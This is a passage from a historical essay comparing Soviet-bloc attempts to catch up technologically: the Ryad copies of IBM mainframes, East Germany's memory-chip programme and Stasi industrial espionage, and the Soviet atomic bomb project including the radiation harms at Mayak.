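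IBM also sold service, which could not be copied from a manual. Its staff installed computers, trained users and reported their complaints to the designers. Goodman explains that processors typically counted for more towards a Soviet plant's quota than printers or disks, and service counted for even less. The CIA estimated that a Soviet computer centre needed two and a half to three times as many people as a Western one and ran its machine for 11 or 12 hours a day, when 16 to 18 hours made economic sense in the West. In the later 1970s the programme set up a network of regional maintenance centres. Przhijalkovskiy counts this network among the programme's main achievements, with some reason, because users had previously maintained their computers themselves.

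### Output and performance against the plan

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the bloc made about 1,700 Ryad computers between 1971 and 1975, with output rising from 10 in 1971 to 206 in 1973 and 886 in 1975. The Soviet Union made about 80% of the total, nearly all of them ES-1020s and ES-1030s, the two smaller Soviet models. Serial production began late in 1972, about three years behind schedule and, by the report's estimate, nearly ten years after Western companies began making comparable machines. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, noted that very little of the equipment was working at the official unveiling in May 1973. By then, repeated announcements that the computers were about to arrive had caused dissension among the East European partners.

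The machines also fell short of their specifications:

| Model | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Typical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040 | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

The Ryad computers fell 15% to 50% short of their planned speeds, and every model had only a quarter of its planned memory. They stored data in tiny magnetic rings called cores, and the factories had to use rings 0.8 millimetres across instead of the 0.6 in the design. The larger rings needed more power and gave off more heat, which limited how many a machine could hold. Many IBM programs needed more memory than the Ryad computers had, so the shortage undercut the main reason for copying IBM.

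The CIA put output for the five years at 10 to 15 percent of what had been expected. The expected figure is uncertain because the Soviet government never published a target. The analysts relied on signs such as a 1971 remark by Mikhail Rakovsky, a senior planning official, that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available. Output of 1,700 would be 14 percent of the lower number and 11 percent of the higher. Goodman thought output might have been a third of the plan, which implies a target nearer 5,000. The 1967 decree set a goal of 24,300 computers of all kinds by 1975, so planners were at least thinking in numbers as large as Rakovsky's.

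The output figures are also estimates, which analysts pieced together from émigrés' reports, published sources and what American visitors saw at the plants. The analysts called their figures for 1975 tenuous, and that year accounts for about half of the Soviet total. Their earlier forecast had underestimated the switch to Ryad. In 1973 the CIA saw little sign of a mass conversion and expected the Minsk factory to keep expanding production of the old Minsk-32, to 900 a year by 1975. By the end of 1975 the factory had stopped making the Minsk-32.

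Intelligence analysts also wrote for particular readers. Their 1973 report went to the Commerce Department's Office of Export Control, among others, and emphasized how badly Moscow needed Western machinery. Soviet memoirists tend to play down that need because they were defending their careers. Both sides agree that components were poor, disk drives weak and machines unreliable, so there is little reason to doubt those points.

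### Redesign or duplication

Soviet engineers kept IBM's architecture and designed new circuits around the parts their own industry could make. This approach went badly in the ES-1050, one of the larger models. Its designers chose an unusually fast type of chip that ran very hot, and mounted the chips on 12-layer circuit boards. American designers seldom used more than four layers for the same number of such chips, because each extra layer reduced the share of usable boards. Western journals had been full of praise for multilayer boards, and the CIA suspected that Soviet designers did not realize that the engineers who had to make the boards had later lost enthusiasm for them. Some ES-1050s worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation.

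The Ministry of Defence required all the Soviet hardware to survive shocks of 15 times the force of gravity, which Przhijalkovskiy thought made the computers needlessly heavy and expensive. But Levin thought that building one design for both civilian and military customers had fully proved its worth.

East Germany tried to duplicate the original. Its engineers secretly acquired IBM equipment in the 1960s, took it apart, and measured and analysed the parts and circuits. The CIA estimated that the ES-1040 took at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes, more than the roughly 5,000 IBM had put into the System/360's operating system. By the end of 1975 the East Germans were making about 100 ES-1040s a year. Over ten years at that rate, the copying would have taken at least seven person-years of work per machine.

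The ES-1040 was the best computer in the Unified System family. An American manufacturer that examined one reportedly found it highly reliable, and an unmodified IBM operating system ran on it without trouble. The Soviet Union took about a third of the ES-1040s produced.

The East German ES-1040, the most faithful of the copies, contained a good deal of original engineering, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that exact duplication works better than redesign. In 1980 the CIA reported that the circuit board it had examined did not appear to copy any Western board. The connector was apparently an East German design and was remarkably well made. The processor combined features that IBM had never put together in a single model, and the machine was somewhat faster than its nearest IBM counterpart, the 360/50. East Germany also had better workshops than its partners and closer ties with West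 German companies, and both probably mattered more than the method of copying. Soviet engineers had turned to redesign because their factories lacked the manufacturing skills needed to duplicate IBM's parts exactly.

### The memory plant at Yerevan

To make up for a shortage of skills, the Soviet Union bought a finished factory from a Japanese company in the 1970s. The factory made plated-wire memory, which stored data in a thin magnetic film on fine wires. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the company handed over the plant in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, in December 1976, with enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicates. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, more than the company's plants in Japan.

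At full capacity the plant would have made 180 million bits of memory in its first 18 months. It made fewer than 8 million, less than 4.5% of that. A computer with as much memory as a typical ES-1030 needs about a million bits, so the plant made enough for about eight such machines in the time it could have equipped about 180.

The shortfall was attributed to the low quality of Soviet base metals, not to the Japanese equipment. The seller had supplied the tools and instructions, but the plant depended on domestic suppliers for its raw material. The purchase also did not bring Soviet engineers to the frontier. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the plant, because cheaper semiconductor chips were taking the market. Plated wire cost around a dollar a bit, while most other memory cost pennies or less. The purchase made some military sense, since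 plated wire resists radiation and keeps its data when the power fails, and the United States used it in missiles.

Some factories bought from abroad succeeded. A French company helped build a circuit-board plant in Minsk for $55 million. The plant, which Przhijalkovskiy calls the largest in Europe, made a million eight-layer boards a year and supplied the whole Ryad programme. The CIA conceded that such purchases could close a particular gap, at least for a time.

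### How far behind in 1985

By November 1984 the analysts had enough information to compare the two countries by type of equipment. They measured each lag by the first deliveries of civilian products.

| Equipment | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| Minicomputers (16-bit) | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Large multi-user software | 5–10 |
| High-performance disk drives | about 10 |
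| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

Here, "mainframes" means the Unified System machines and their IBM counterparts. The supercomputer figure assumes that the first Soviet supercomputer would not appear before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one. Disk and tape drives ranked worst, and they depended heavily on bearings, coatings and precision mechanical parts from industries with other priorities.

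When the analysts also accounted for quantity, quality and price, they estimated that the lag in mainframes was about four years longer. If computing power doubles every two years, a lag of seven or eight years makes the leader's machines 11 to 16 times as powerful, and four more years makes them 45 to 64 times as powerful. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that the Soviet figure was a hundredth to a thousandth of that. Such small volumes also gave Soviet factories less practice at raising their yields.

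Academic specialists judged the Unified System less harshly. In *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, Goodman and Davis (1978) accepted that the family was backward by Western and Japanese standards but considered it technologically, politically and economically important. A year later Goodman argued that the bloc had learned to make reasonably modern computers in quantity and now effectively possessed the world's second-largest computer company. Users had disk storage, printers that could handle the Russian alphabet, and card readers that no longer crushed the cards. According to Przhijalkovskiy, about 72% of Soviet computers belonged to the Unified System by 1979.

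Goodman compared the Soviet Union with its own past, while the CIA compared it with the United States, so their judgements conflict less than they seem to. The CIA's comparison is the relevant one for frontier computing capability, and by that measure the programme did not catch up. The domestic gains were also limited in places. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have about 5,000 Ryads in use by 1980, enough to equip fewer than 5% of its industrial enterprises.

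### The shortest possible lag

A copier cannot normally start until the leader has shipped something to copy, and it then needs time to turn the copy into a product. So

lag = delay before starting + the copier's own time to series production

Levin's preliminary design for the first Ryad computers came in 1967, about two years after IBM's first System/360 deliveries. Reaching production took another five years. Some of that time was spent arguing over licences and foreign partners, so indecision could explain the lag.

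That excuse does not apply to the second generation, Ryad-2, which was modeled on IBM's System/370. The 370 appeared in 1970–71, and the chief designers were discussing a successor to the first Ryads by July 1972. Customers received the first of the new Soviet machines in 1977, and the CIA put the typical lag behind the IBM counterparts at seven to eight years, the same as before. Even if the designers had started on the day IBM shipped the 370, they would still have been about five years behind because of their own development time. IBM also kept bringing out new machines in the meantime, and was already selling the 370 when the first Ryads went into serial production.

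Compatibility alone did not require so long a delay. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan began making 370-compatible computers in 1975–76, before the first Ryad-2 deliveries. They had better components and factories, which shortened the second term of the sum.

A country that copies another's computers also depends on that country to decide what is worth building. Goodman thought that Soviet planners, who lacked the constant exchange American makers had with their customers, had little choice but to wait and see what the West did next. Once they had committed to IBM's architecture, they had to follow its changes. Soviet officials held talks with IBM about cooperation in 1975 and 1976, but Washington withheld approval, and the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

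How long copying takes depends on the object. Analysts noted in 1985 that even a novice could copy a program immediately, given one original. (Distillation, which needs only a stronger AI model's outputs, is closer to this case than to copying a mainframe.) The analysts thought a team of engineers would need one to four years just to work out a microprocessor's design. The Soviet copies of American microprocessors that they had identified went into production four to seven years after the originals, so even a chip that engineers understood could take years more to manufacture. East Germany would soon face the same difficulty with memory chips.

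## East Germany's memory-chip programme

East Germany made the best computer in the Unified System, the ES-1040, but its chips were years behind Western ones. In June 1977 the Central Committee of the ruling Socialist Unity Party resolved to speed up the development and production of microelectronics. By 1988 the state had invested about 14 billion marks in the industry, and the secret police, the Stasi, had stolen designs for it. The best-known result was the U61000, a memory chip that engineers presented to the party leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988. It stored about a million bits (one megabit), or some 35 typed pages (Marotz 2014, *On the way to world class*).

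### The years before 1977

Some East German scientists took up chips before the party did. In 1961, the year the American company Fairchild put the first integrated circuits on the market, the state founded a research centre for them in Dresden under the physicist Werner Hartmann. Augustine (2003), in *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR*, thinks the country's chances were reasonable then. It had physicists who understood semiconductors, and the Japanese company that became Sony had started making transistors in 1954 with 120 employees and very modest workshops.

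Officials praised the centre but largely left it to itself. At least thirteen senior officials were responsible for it at some point between 1961 and 1963. Builders kept leaving its half-finished laboratories for other jobs because the site was not on the list of economically important projects. In 1963 the optical company Carl Zeiss Jena refused to help develop machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon, since its microscopes earned hard currency, and it agreed only in 1966. The government forbade Hartmann to visit chipmakers in the United States and Japan. Planners also favoured a rival technique, which laid down circuits as thin films on glass or ceramic. Hartmann too thought for a time that it had promise, but it never produced satisfactory transistors. The centre did not begin developing integrated circuits until 1966.

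Hartmann opposed copying. In a memorandum of April 1964 he argued that reproducing components already on the world market would bring no real mastery of the technology and would leave the country years behind. He wanted to import equipment and exchange scientists with other countries. The authorities removed him in 1974, and he died six months before Honecker received the U61000.

Honecker took over the party in 1971 and moved money into housing, consumer goods and energy. The figures here come from Gerhard Barkleit, a physicist who worked in East German semiconductor research (Roesler, Barkleit and colleagues, 1997, in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*). By 1974 investment in electrical engineering and electronics had fallen to 68.4% of its 1970 level, just as chips were becoming a key technology in the West. A 1977 comparison for the Central Committee put East Germany six to seven years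 behind in memory chips and microprocessors and up to nine years behind in the machines for making them. East German equipment was between a tenth and a third as productive as the best, and costs were five to ten times as high. The experts had accurate information about the United States and Japan. Their information about the Soviet Union was less accurate, Dale notes in *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, because their closest ally kept its electronics secret.

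### Money, organisation and machines

The chip programme's 14 billion marks over the twelve years from 1977 to 1988 average about 1.2 billion a year. Günter Mittag, who ran economic policy for the party, told the Politburo that energy took 12.1 billion marks in 1988, or 28.1% of industrial investment (Mittag and Honecker 1988, *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988*). Total industrial investment was therefore about 43 billion, and the chip programme's annual average was less than 3% of that. The programme's true share in the late 1980s was probably well above the average, and Dale cites a wider count of "scores of billions". Even so, the state concentrated more heavily on energy than on chips. The wider count was also less than any one of the leading international chip companies was investing.

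In 1978 the government merged the main chip plants into a *Kombinat*, a group of state enterprises under one management, with headquarters in Erfurt. The Dresden centre developed new chips and processes, the Erfurt and Frankfurt an der Oder plants made them, and Zeiss supplied special equipment. In 1986 the leadership ordered a one-megabit chip from Dresden, according to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*. That July it also transferred the Dresden centre to Zeiss. Barkleit says the transfer considerably delayed important projects.

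Engineers called their usual method *Nacherfinden*, or "re-inventing". They obtained at least one example of a western chip, worked out its logic under a microscope, and then developed a process for making it on the machines they had. At around one megabit, the features became so small that copying a chip took more effort than designing a new one. A microscope showed a chip's layout but not its manufacturing process, which engineers had to infer from elaborate electrical measurements.

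East Germany also tried to buy the knowledge. The Japanese company Toshiba secretly licensed its 64-kilobit chip to the East Germans but altered the design so that nobody could trace it. The changes caused trouble in Erfurt even though Toshiba had supplied complete documentation, and in 1987 so many chips were faulty that the shortage threatened the following year's economic plan. Japan had promised in a July 1986 trade agreement with the United States to watch its chip exports more closely, and Toshiba broke off the relationship. Erfurt asked for a licence for the next chip, the 256-kilobit, but did not get one.

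Mittag told the Politburo that making a one-megabit chip required 84 types of specialised equipment. East Germany had agreed to develop 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and other members of Comecon, the Soviet bloc's trade organisation, 7. The remaining 15 would most likely have come from the West. In 1987 the Soviet Union delivered 363 million marks' worth of components instead of the 607 million it had promised. Soviet buyers had complaints too. One of Zeiss's top machines reached only about a twentieth of the performance advertised in its brochure.

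### The chip in Honecker's hands

The U61000 was the first one-megabit chip in the Soviet bloc. Park (2019) recounts in *Made in GDR* that engineers unrolled a printout of its circuit diagram, several metres long, for a ceremony. Shortly beforehand, some staff had swapped the original chip for a similar one, and a former employee still has the original.

Toshiba had been mass-producing its one-megabit chip for two years and was developing a four-megabit successor. The Dresden centre made the U61000 only in small quantities, and the specialists Barkleit cites put the East German industry's lag in 1988 at five to seven years, well beyond the two years the ceremony suggested and hardly better than in 1977. The programme had kept pace with the frontier without gaining on it. Semiconductor output grew by almost 800% in eight years, but the country's share of the world electronics market fell from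 0.8% to 0.4% over the 1980s. Slides from an East Berlin electronics centre, which museum-digital dates to 1988, show no sign of catching up in memory chips and include a forecast that the gap would widen.

Some of the leadership wanted to stop building chip factories. In spring 1988 Gerhard Schürer, head of the State Planning Commission, proposed to Honecker that the country pause construction and put the money into machinery, which sold well. Honecker passed the paper to Mittag, who rejected the idea as incomprehensible and wrong, and the Politburo kept building. Mittag argued that every modern industrial state was concentrating its investment on microelectronics and that East German machine tools would not sell without it. He could also point to profits. The state received 202 marks for every 100 marks' worth of integrated circuits it exported to socialist countries, and 442 for every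 100 marks' worth of large computers. But those customers had few other places to buy, and the electronics industry ran at a small loss on its exports to the West.

### What a chip cost

In 1989 a 256-kilobit chip cost East Germany 534 marks to make, when the world price was 17 marks, according to Eurozine's *Sudden entrepreneurs*. Dale puts the cost at 538 marks and the world price at about 4 West German marks. Barkleit notes that Japanese companies had driven the price in America down from 25 dollars to 2 in the mid-1980s.

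The three world prices are probably the same price in three currencies. Two dollars was worth roughly 4 West German marks in the later 1980s, and it cost the East German state nearly four of its own marks to earn one West German mark. That rate follows from *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen*, a secret report that Schürer, Beil and colleagues (1989) wrote for the Politburo. They thought the country would have to give up 30 billion marks of domestic output to keep its western debt from rising by about 8 billion West German marks. At that rate, 4 West German marks come to about 15 East German ones, close to Eurozine's 17. The chip therefore cost about 30 times the world price. Dividing 538 East German marks by 4 West German ones gives a ratio of more than 130, but this treats the two currencies as equal. Marotz's claim that the U61000 would have cost 100 times as much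 as its western counterpart may be exaggerated for the same reason.

Two things made East German chips so expensive, and a formula separates them:

cost per good chip = fixed costs / number of good chips + cost of a wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

East Germany made about half a million of its 256-kilobit chips, while a normal run internationally was 120 million. Suppose, using invented numbers chosen to land near the real cost, that development and the factory cost 200 million marks, and that a finished wafer costs 2,000 marks and carries 100 chips. Over half a million chips, the fixed costs come to 400 marks per chip. At a yield of 15%, the wafer adds 133 marks, for a total of 533. With a run of 120 million and a yield of 80%, the same factory and wafers would give a chip for about 27 marks. Better engineers could have raised the yield, but most of the difference in this example comes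 from volume, and East Germany needed more customers to spread the fixed costs.

The runs were short partly because East Germany made so many kinds of chip. The country met between 50% and 83% of its own need for microelectronic components, depending on the estimate, while West Germany met 20% to 30%. Schürer later wrote that East Germany had tried to make 40% to 60% of the world's product range, which he called "commercial madness". In October 1989 he and his colleagues reported that chips cost several times the international level and that the state was spending over 3 billion marks a year to subsidise their use and export. This subsidy was more than twice the programme's average annual investment.

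### What the Stasi obtained

The Stasi's department for scientific and technical espionage had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. Its informants in the West were often middle-ranking engineers, one of them at Texas Instruments, and computers and electronics were their most frequent target. When Toshiba withdrew, the Stasi's Erfurt office looked for other ways to get the company's 64- and 256-kilobit chip designs. A secretive state trading organisation under Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski bought embargoed machines through intermediaries. East Germany also imported two entire chip factories.

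Western chipmakers knew about the copying. When East German engineers opened a processor made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, they found a message in Cyrillic from its designers, who asked when they would finally stop stealing. The engineers copied the chip anyway. It was not sold separately, and the Stasi concluded in a report that somebody must have destroyed a valuable computer to get it.

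Secrecy made the smuggled machines harder to use. Officials removed nameplates and manuals so that the engineers would not learn who had made the machines, though Barkleit says that anyone interested knew. Suppliers charged extra for the risk and could not service the machines. Engineers could not openly discuss problems with the machines' designers or with many of their own colleagues. For the one-megabit chip, the programme pursued two incompatible technologies, one with the Soviet Union and one with a Japanese partner.

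Secrecy about western suppliers also hindered a plan to ease East Germany's debts by selling complete chip factories to less advanced countries. In the late 1980s the projects included a laboratory for the University of São Paulo, worth about 40 million dollars. The buyers had to know which machines they would get, so a manager in Dresden drew up a list that included the western suppliers. An informant at Zeiss told the Stasi, which stepped in to stop the disclosure. In June 1989 a state secretary ruled that the country could export chip factories only if this did not reveal its sources. East Germany ceased to exist before it had completed any of the projects.

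### What espionage was worth

The Stasi's records allow an unusually direct estimate of how industrial espionage affected East German productivity. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses a surviving database of 189,725 items that informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. It assigns each item to one or more industries by its keywords, then compares the flow of information with the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany, which is the difference in output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

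The economists tested whether the gap closed faster in industries about which the Stasi had recently learned more, allowing for research spending in both countries and for how far behind each industry had started. The Stasi might still have sent spies to industries that were going to improve anyway, so the economists repeated the analysis using only informants who had been in place from the beginning, and again using the sudden loss of informants. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects. They also found that East German espionage had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if the effect came from the stolen information.

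BSE's summary, *The benefits of industrial espionage*, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the information an industry received, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points. The published study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), concludes that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower without espionage, a much larger effect than the working paper had suggested. An industry at 50% of the western level, for example, would have been at about 43%. For electronics, the working paper estimated that without espionage the gap in 1989 would have been 562% instead of 416%, making relative productivity roughly a quarter lower.

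Most of the gain from espionage came from a small number of high-quality items, and the effect was strongest in industries already close to the West German level. Electronics was far from that level, so its large benefit probably reflects the quantity of material the Stasi collected. Espionage also displaced open research, which Glitz and Meyersson measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued from Stasi files that the espionage programme failed, because secrecy conflicted with the openness science needs and East Germany's own innovation suffered. Glitz and Meyersson accept that research was damaged but judge espionage a success overall.

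The lost patents may have mattered less than Macrakis feared. Frieling (2021), in *Innovation Under Central Planning*, found no significant relationship between patenting and later productivity growth across 16 East German sectors from 1950 to 1989. If domestic inventions rarely made factories more productive, the country lost little by stealing technology instead of developing its own, at least in the short run. But an economy can become more productive without approaching the frontier in its most difficult product. Espionage slowed the decline of East German electronics, but the programme could not make memory chips cheaply.

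### Planning, isolation or embargo

Barkleit blames the system, arguing that the party, the state administration and the Stasi, which ran the economy together, were not up to the task. The turnover of thirteen officials in Dresden and the cuts after 1970 support his view. So does the earlier failure of the aircraft industry, which the state built up to 25,000 employees in the 1950s and closed in 1961.

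According to Dale's review of books by Olaf Klenke, Barkleit and Raymond Stokes, Klenke replies that planning cannot be the main cause, since the same system had grown quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. He points instead to a change in the West, where companies from the 1960s spread research and production across borders and sold worldwide. By the 1980s chipmakers were among the leaders in this. East Germany was shut out and sold mainly to its allies, a market too small to pay for each new generation of chips.

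Klenke's explanation fits the cost figures well, but it leaves open why Comecon could not have served as a larger common market. Its members planned separately, and their currencies were not convertible. The East German leadership objected to importing chips from Czechoslovakia, ostensibly because the chips were backward, though Dale suspects it also wanted a monopoly. These obstacles came largely from central planning, so the two explanations overlap. Barkleit and Klenke also agree that East Germany did not freely choose self-sufficiency, and party leaders knew they could not develop the industry alone.

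Stokes looks further back, to what East Germany had in 1945. The Soviet Union took away at least a third of the industrial capacity in its zone, and more in research-intensive industries, along with thousands of specialists. On some estimates, East German productivity was already only half the West German level in 1950. This helps explain why the whole economy was poorer, but it explains less of the failure in chips, because Hartmann had learned his trade before 1945 and had a research centre in 1961. His main problem was that the state neglected the centre for the next sixteen years. Stokes also suggests that East Germany should have left the most advanced chips to American and Japanese companies. Dale disagrees, because machine tools, the country's main high-value export to the West, depended on those chips.

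The embargo hurt the programme. The United States blocked the sale of a pilot production line to the Soviet bloc in the 1960s, and CoCom's lists became stricter under Presidents Carter and Reagan. These restrictions forced the programme to pay more for machines that nobody would service, and led Toshiba to disguise its design. West Germany, by contrast, built its chip industry largely on American technology. But East Germany itself kept Hartmann at home in 1965 and cut the electronics budget after 1970, and it was already six or seven years behind when it made chips a priority.

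The embargo also protected the industry from Western competition. When East Germany was about to start series production of a 16-bit processor that it hoped to sell throughout Comecon, CoCom's members took that type of chip off the embargo list, so the intended customers could buy from the West. Without an embargo, East German factories would have had better machines but almost no buyers. On this evidence, the embargo explains much of why the country tried to make so many products itself, but less of why it made them badly.

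### Dresden after 1990

German unification ended both the embargo and the protected market. The effect on a sister plant in East Berlin, which made electronic components and picture tubes, was typical. Its workforce fell from about 9,000 in 1989 to about 1,000 three years later. Samsung bought the picture-tube works with large subsidies and ran it until 2005, and former engineers founded more than a dozen small companies, several of which still exist. By 1997, the number of people working in research and development across eastern Germany had fallen to 17% of its 1989 level.

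Dresden did better than most places. Hartmann's research centre survived as a private company, ZMD, until the American chipmaker IDT bought it in 2015. Siemens and the American company AMD built large chip factories in the city in the 1990s, and hundreds of technology companies now work in the region between Dresden and Chemnitz, known as Silicon Saxony. The new factories depended on western capital, western technology and heavy subsidies, so Park gives the Politburo too much credit by tracing this growth back to its 1986 decision. But the programme had trained engineers to work in chip factories, and they were still there when the companies arrived. Wolf (2024) finds the same pattern in eastern German industry more widely. Where high-value manufacturing recovered, it drew on skills from the socialist period and also needed an active regional industrial policy.

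## The Soviet atomic bomb, its reactors and the N1 Moon rocket

The atomic bomb is the best Soviet case for concentrating resources. The project had both the party leadership's attention and first claim on the country's resources, whereas East Germany's chip programme had only the attention. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee to build a bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge. The first Soviet bomb exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949.

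### One authority over every supplier

The committee could give binding orders to any ministry. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) lists its members, who included the head of the State Planning Committee, the party secretary Georgy Malenkov and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. Below the committee, the new First Chief Directorate ran the laboratories, mines and factories. Stalin forbade other agencies to interfere with the directorate or even to ask what it was doing. In 1950 a ministry could keep the best memory tubes for its own computer and cripple Lebedev's. Nobody could withhold supplies from Beria in this way, and he took over the plants he needed.

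He also had prisoners. In April 1945 the uranium mines of Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths. The secret police had already decided to send deported Crimean Tatars and convicts with useful skills there, and 2,295 prisoners were at work by August, according to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, by the biologist Zhores Medvedev. By 1950 the mines employed more than 18,000 people. About 45,000 more, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium complex in the Urals later named Mayak. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* puts the total at all sites in the late 1940s in the hundreds of thousands, including builders.

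The Central Asian ore was very poor. In 1949 miners dug 407,500 tons of it to get 200 tons of uranium, a content of about 0.05%. Mines in Soviet-controlled eastern Europe supplied almost five times as much uranium that year, and the first experimental reactor ran on uranium that Soviet teams had found in Germany.

Beria drove the managers with threats. When a plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion kept breaking down in 1948, he gave its engineers three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning to get ready for prison. They replaced machines and motors, but the plant still enriched uranium to only 75%. A uranium bomb needed 94%, so the project had to enrich it the rest of the way with a 6,000-ton electromagnet. These problems didn't delay the first bomb, because the committee had paid for several ways of making bomb fuel at once and plutonium was ready sooner.

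### The forecasts and the stolen design

American analysts expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates from October 1946, when they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In June 1947 they calculated that the Soviets could not have one before January 1950, even if the Soviet project moved as fast as the American one had. From July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The British forecast was closer, at January 1951.

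The analysts assumed that a shortage of uranium ore would hold the project back. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. American factories made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for such calcium was in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts trusted their prewar geological surveys over this report. They had also heard that in 1947 the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress", in the words of Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. That was probably true, but Stalin's impatience was weak evidence of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

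| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | just under 4 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 |
| About 100 warheads | 1948 or 1949 | 1953 | 4 to 5 |

Both countries needed just over two and a half years to get from a chain reaction to a bomb, so the Soviet project only matched the American pace, and it had considerable help from espionage. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, admitted in 1992 that his first bomb was a replica. According to Russian accounts, the espionage saved about a year. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies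 a saving of two or three years.

The lower figure may be more accurate for the bomb's design alone. Shamberg reports that Khariton's engineers had solved their design problems by January 1949, but Mayak did not finish the plutonium parts until August. The committee had originally wanted experimental bombs by September 1947. Copying also slowed work on a Soviet design that proved in 1951 to be twice as powerful as the copy at little more than half the weight. Fuchs and other spies also sent material on reactors and on uranium and plutonium, which probably saved time in production, where the project was most pressed for time.

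In 1953 the Soviet Union had about 100 warheads and the United States had 1,169. The Soviet lag in time had hardly changed, but American production had been doubling roughly every fifteen months.

### Why it worked for a bomb

A copy of a four-year-old American bomb could still destroy a city, and a few dozen could deter an attack. Catching up was harder in computing, because a copy of a four-year-old IBM machine was already out of date and a country needed thousands of computers. The bomb's designers also knew that a working bomb existed and that their goal would not change before they reached it. The Ryad designers had barely started series production when IBM was already selling its next family of computers.

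Cost hardly mattered to the Soviet bomb project. Processing a ton of irradiated uranium took 11.6 tons of nitric acid and 11 tons of sodium acetate, and it yielded about 100 grams of plutonium. A warhead needed roughly 5 kilograms, which meant processing about 50 tons of uranium with 580 tons of nitric acid. An industry that had to sell its product could not have worked that way for long. Stalin was the bomb's only customer, and unlike a computer, it needed no printers, programs or maintenance network.

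The nuclear project also drew on strong science. Before the war, Soviet physicists had built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and several had trained at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford. East Germany also had good physicists when it began work on semiconductors, but it left them without builders or equipment. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014), a study of the Soviet Moon rocket, calls the nuclear project "the exception and not the rule" among large Soviet projects.

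### Radiation at Mayak

The speed of the project harmed Mayak's workers. Most countries now limit nuclear workers to an average radiation dose of 20 millisieverts a year. The average worker at Mayak's first reactor received about 940 millisieverts in 1949, and the average at the plant that separated plutonium from the spent fuel was about 1,130 in 1951. Doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than 1,500 Mayak workers.

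Recklessness probably did save time at least once. In January 1949 the reactor's aluminium tubes were leaking, and the managers had to empty it. Discharging the fuel in the normal way would have lost much of it, so they had people lift some 39,000 uranium slugs out through the top for reuse. Kurchatov took a heavy dose of radiation while helping to sort them. The reactor held about 150 tons of uranium. At the 1948 rate, mines at home and abroad needed three months to produce that much, and purifying and shaping it would have taken longer. But the leaks came partly from haste, because the builders had installed tubes without a protective coating, and the repair stopped the reactor for two months.

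Dumping waste in the Techa river did not speed up the first bomb, though it may have helped to build up the stockpile sooner. Between 1949 and 1956 Mayak put 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. The waste contained about 2.75 million curies of radioactivity (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second), 95% of which entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, after the first test. About 28,000 people lived along the river, and the authorities moved about 7,500 of them, most of them years later. A long-term study of the villagers attributed to the radiation about 2.5% of their deaths from solid cancers and more than half of their deaths from leukaemia.

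After 1951 Mayak kept more of its worst waste in tanks. The cooling failed in one tank, the nitrate and acetate salts inside dried out and heated up, and on 29 September 1957 the tank exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The blast released 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most fell near the tank, but 2 million curies drifted over an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated nearly 11,000 of them. The plant went on making plutonium. Soviet officials admitted the accident only in 1989, though Medvedev, by then in exile, had written about it in 1976.

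### American plants

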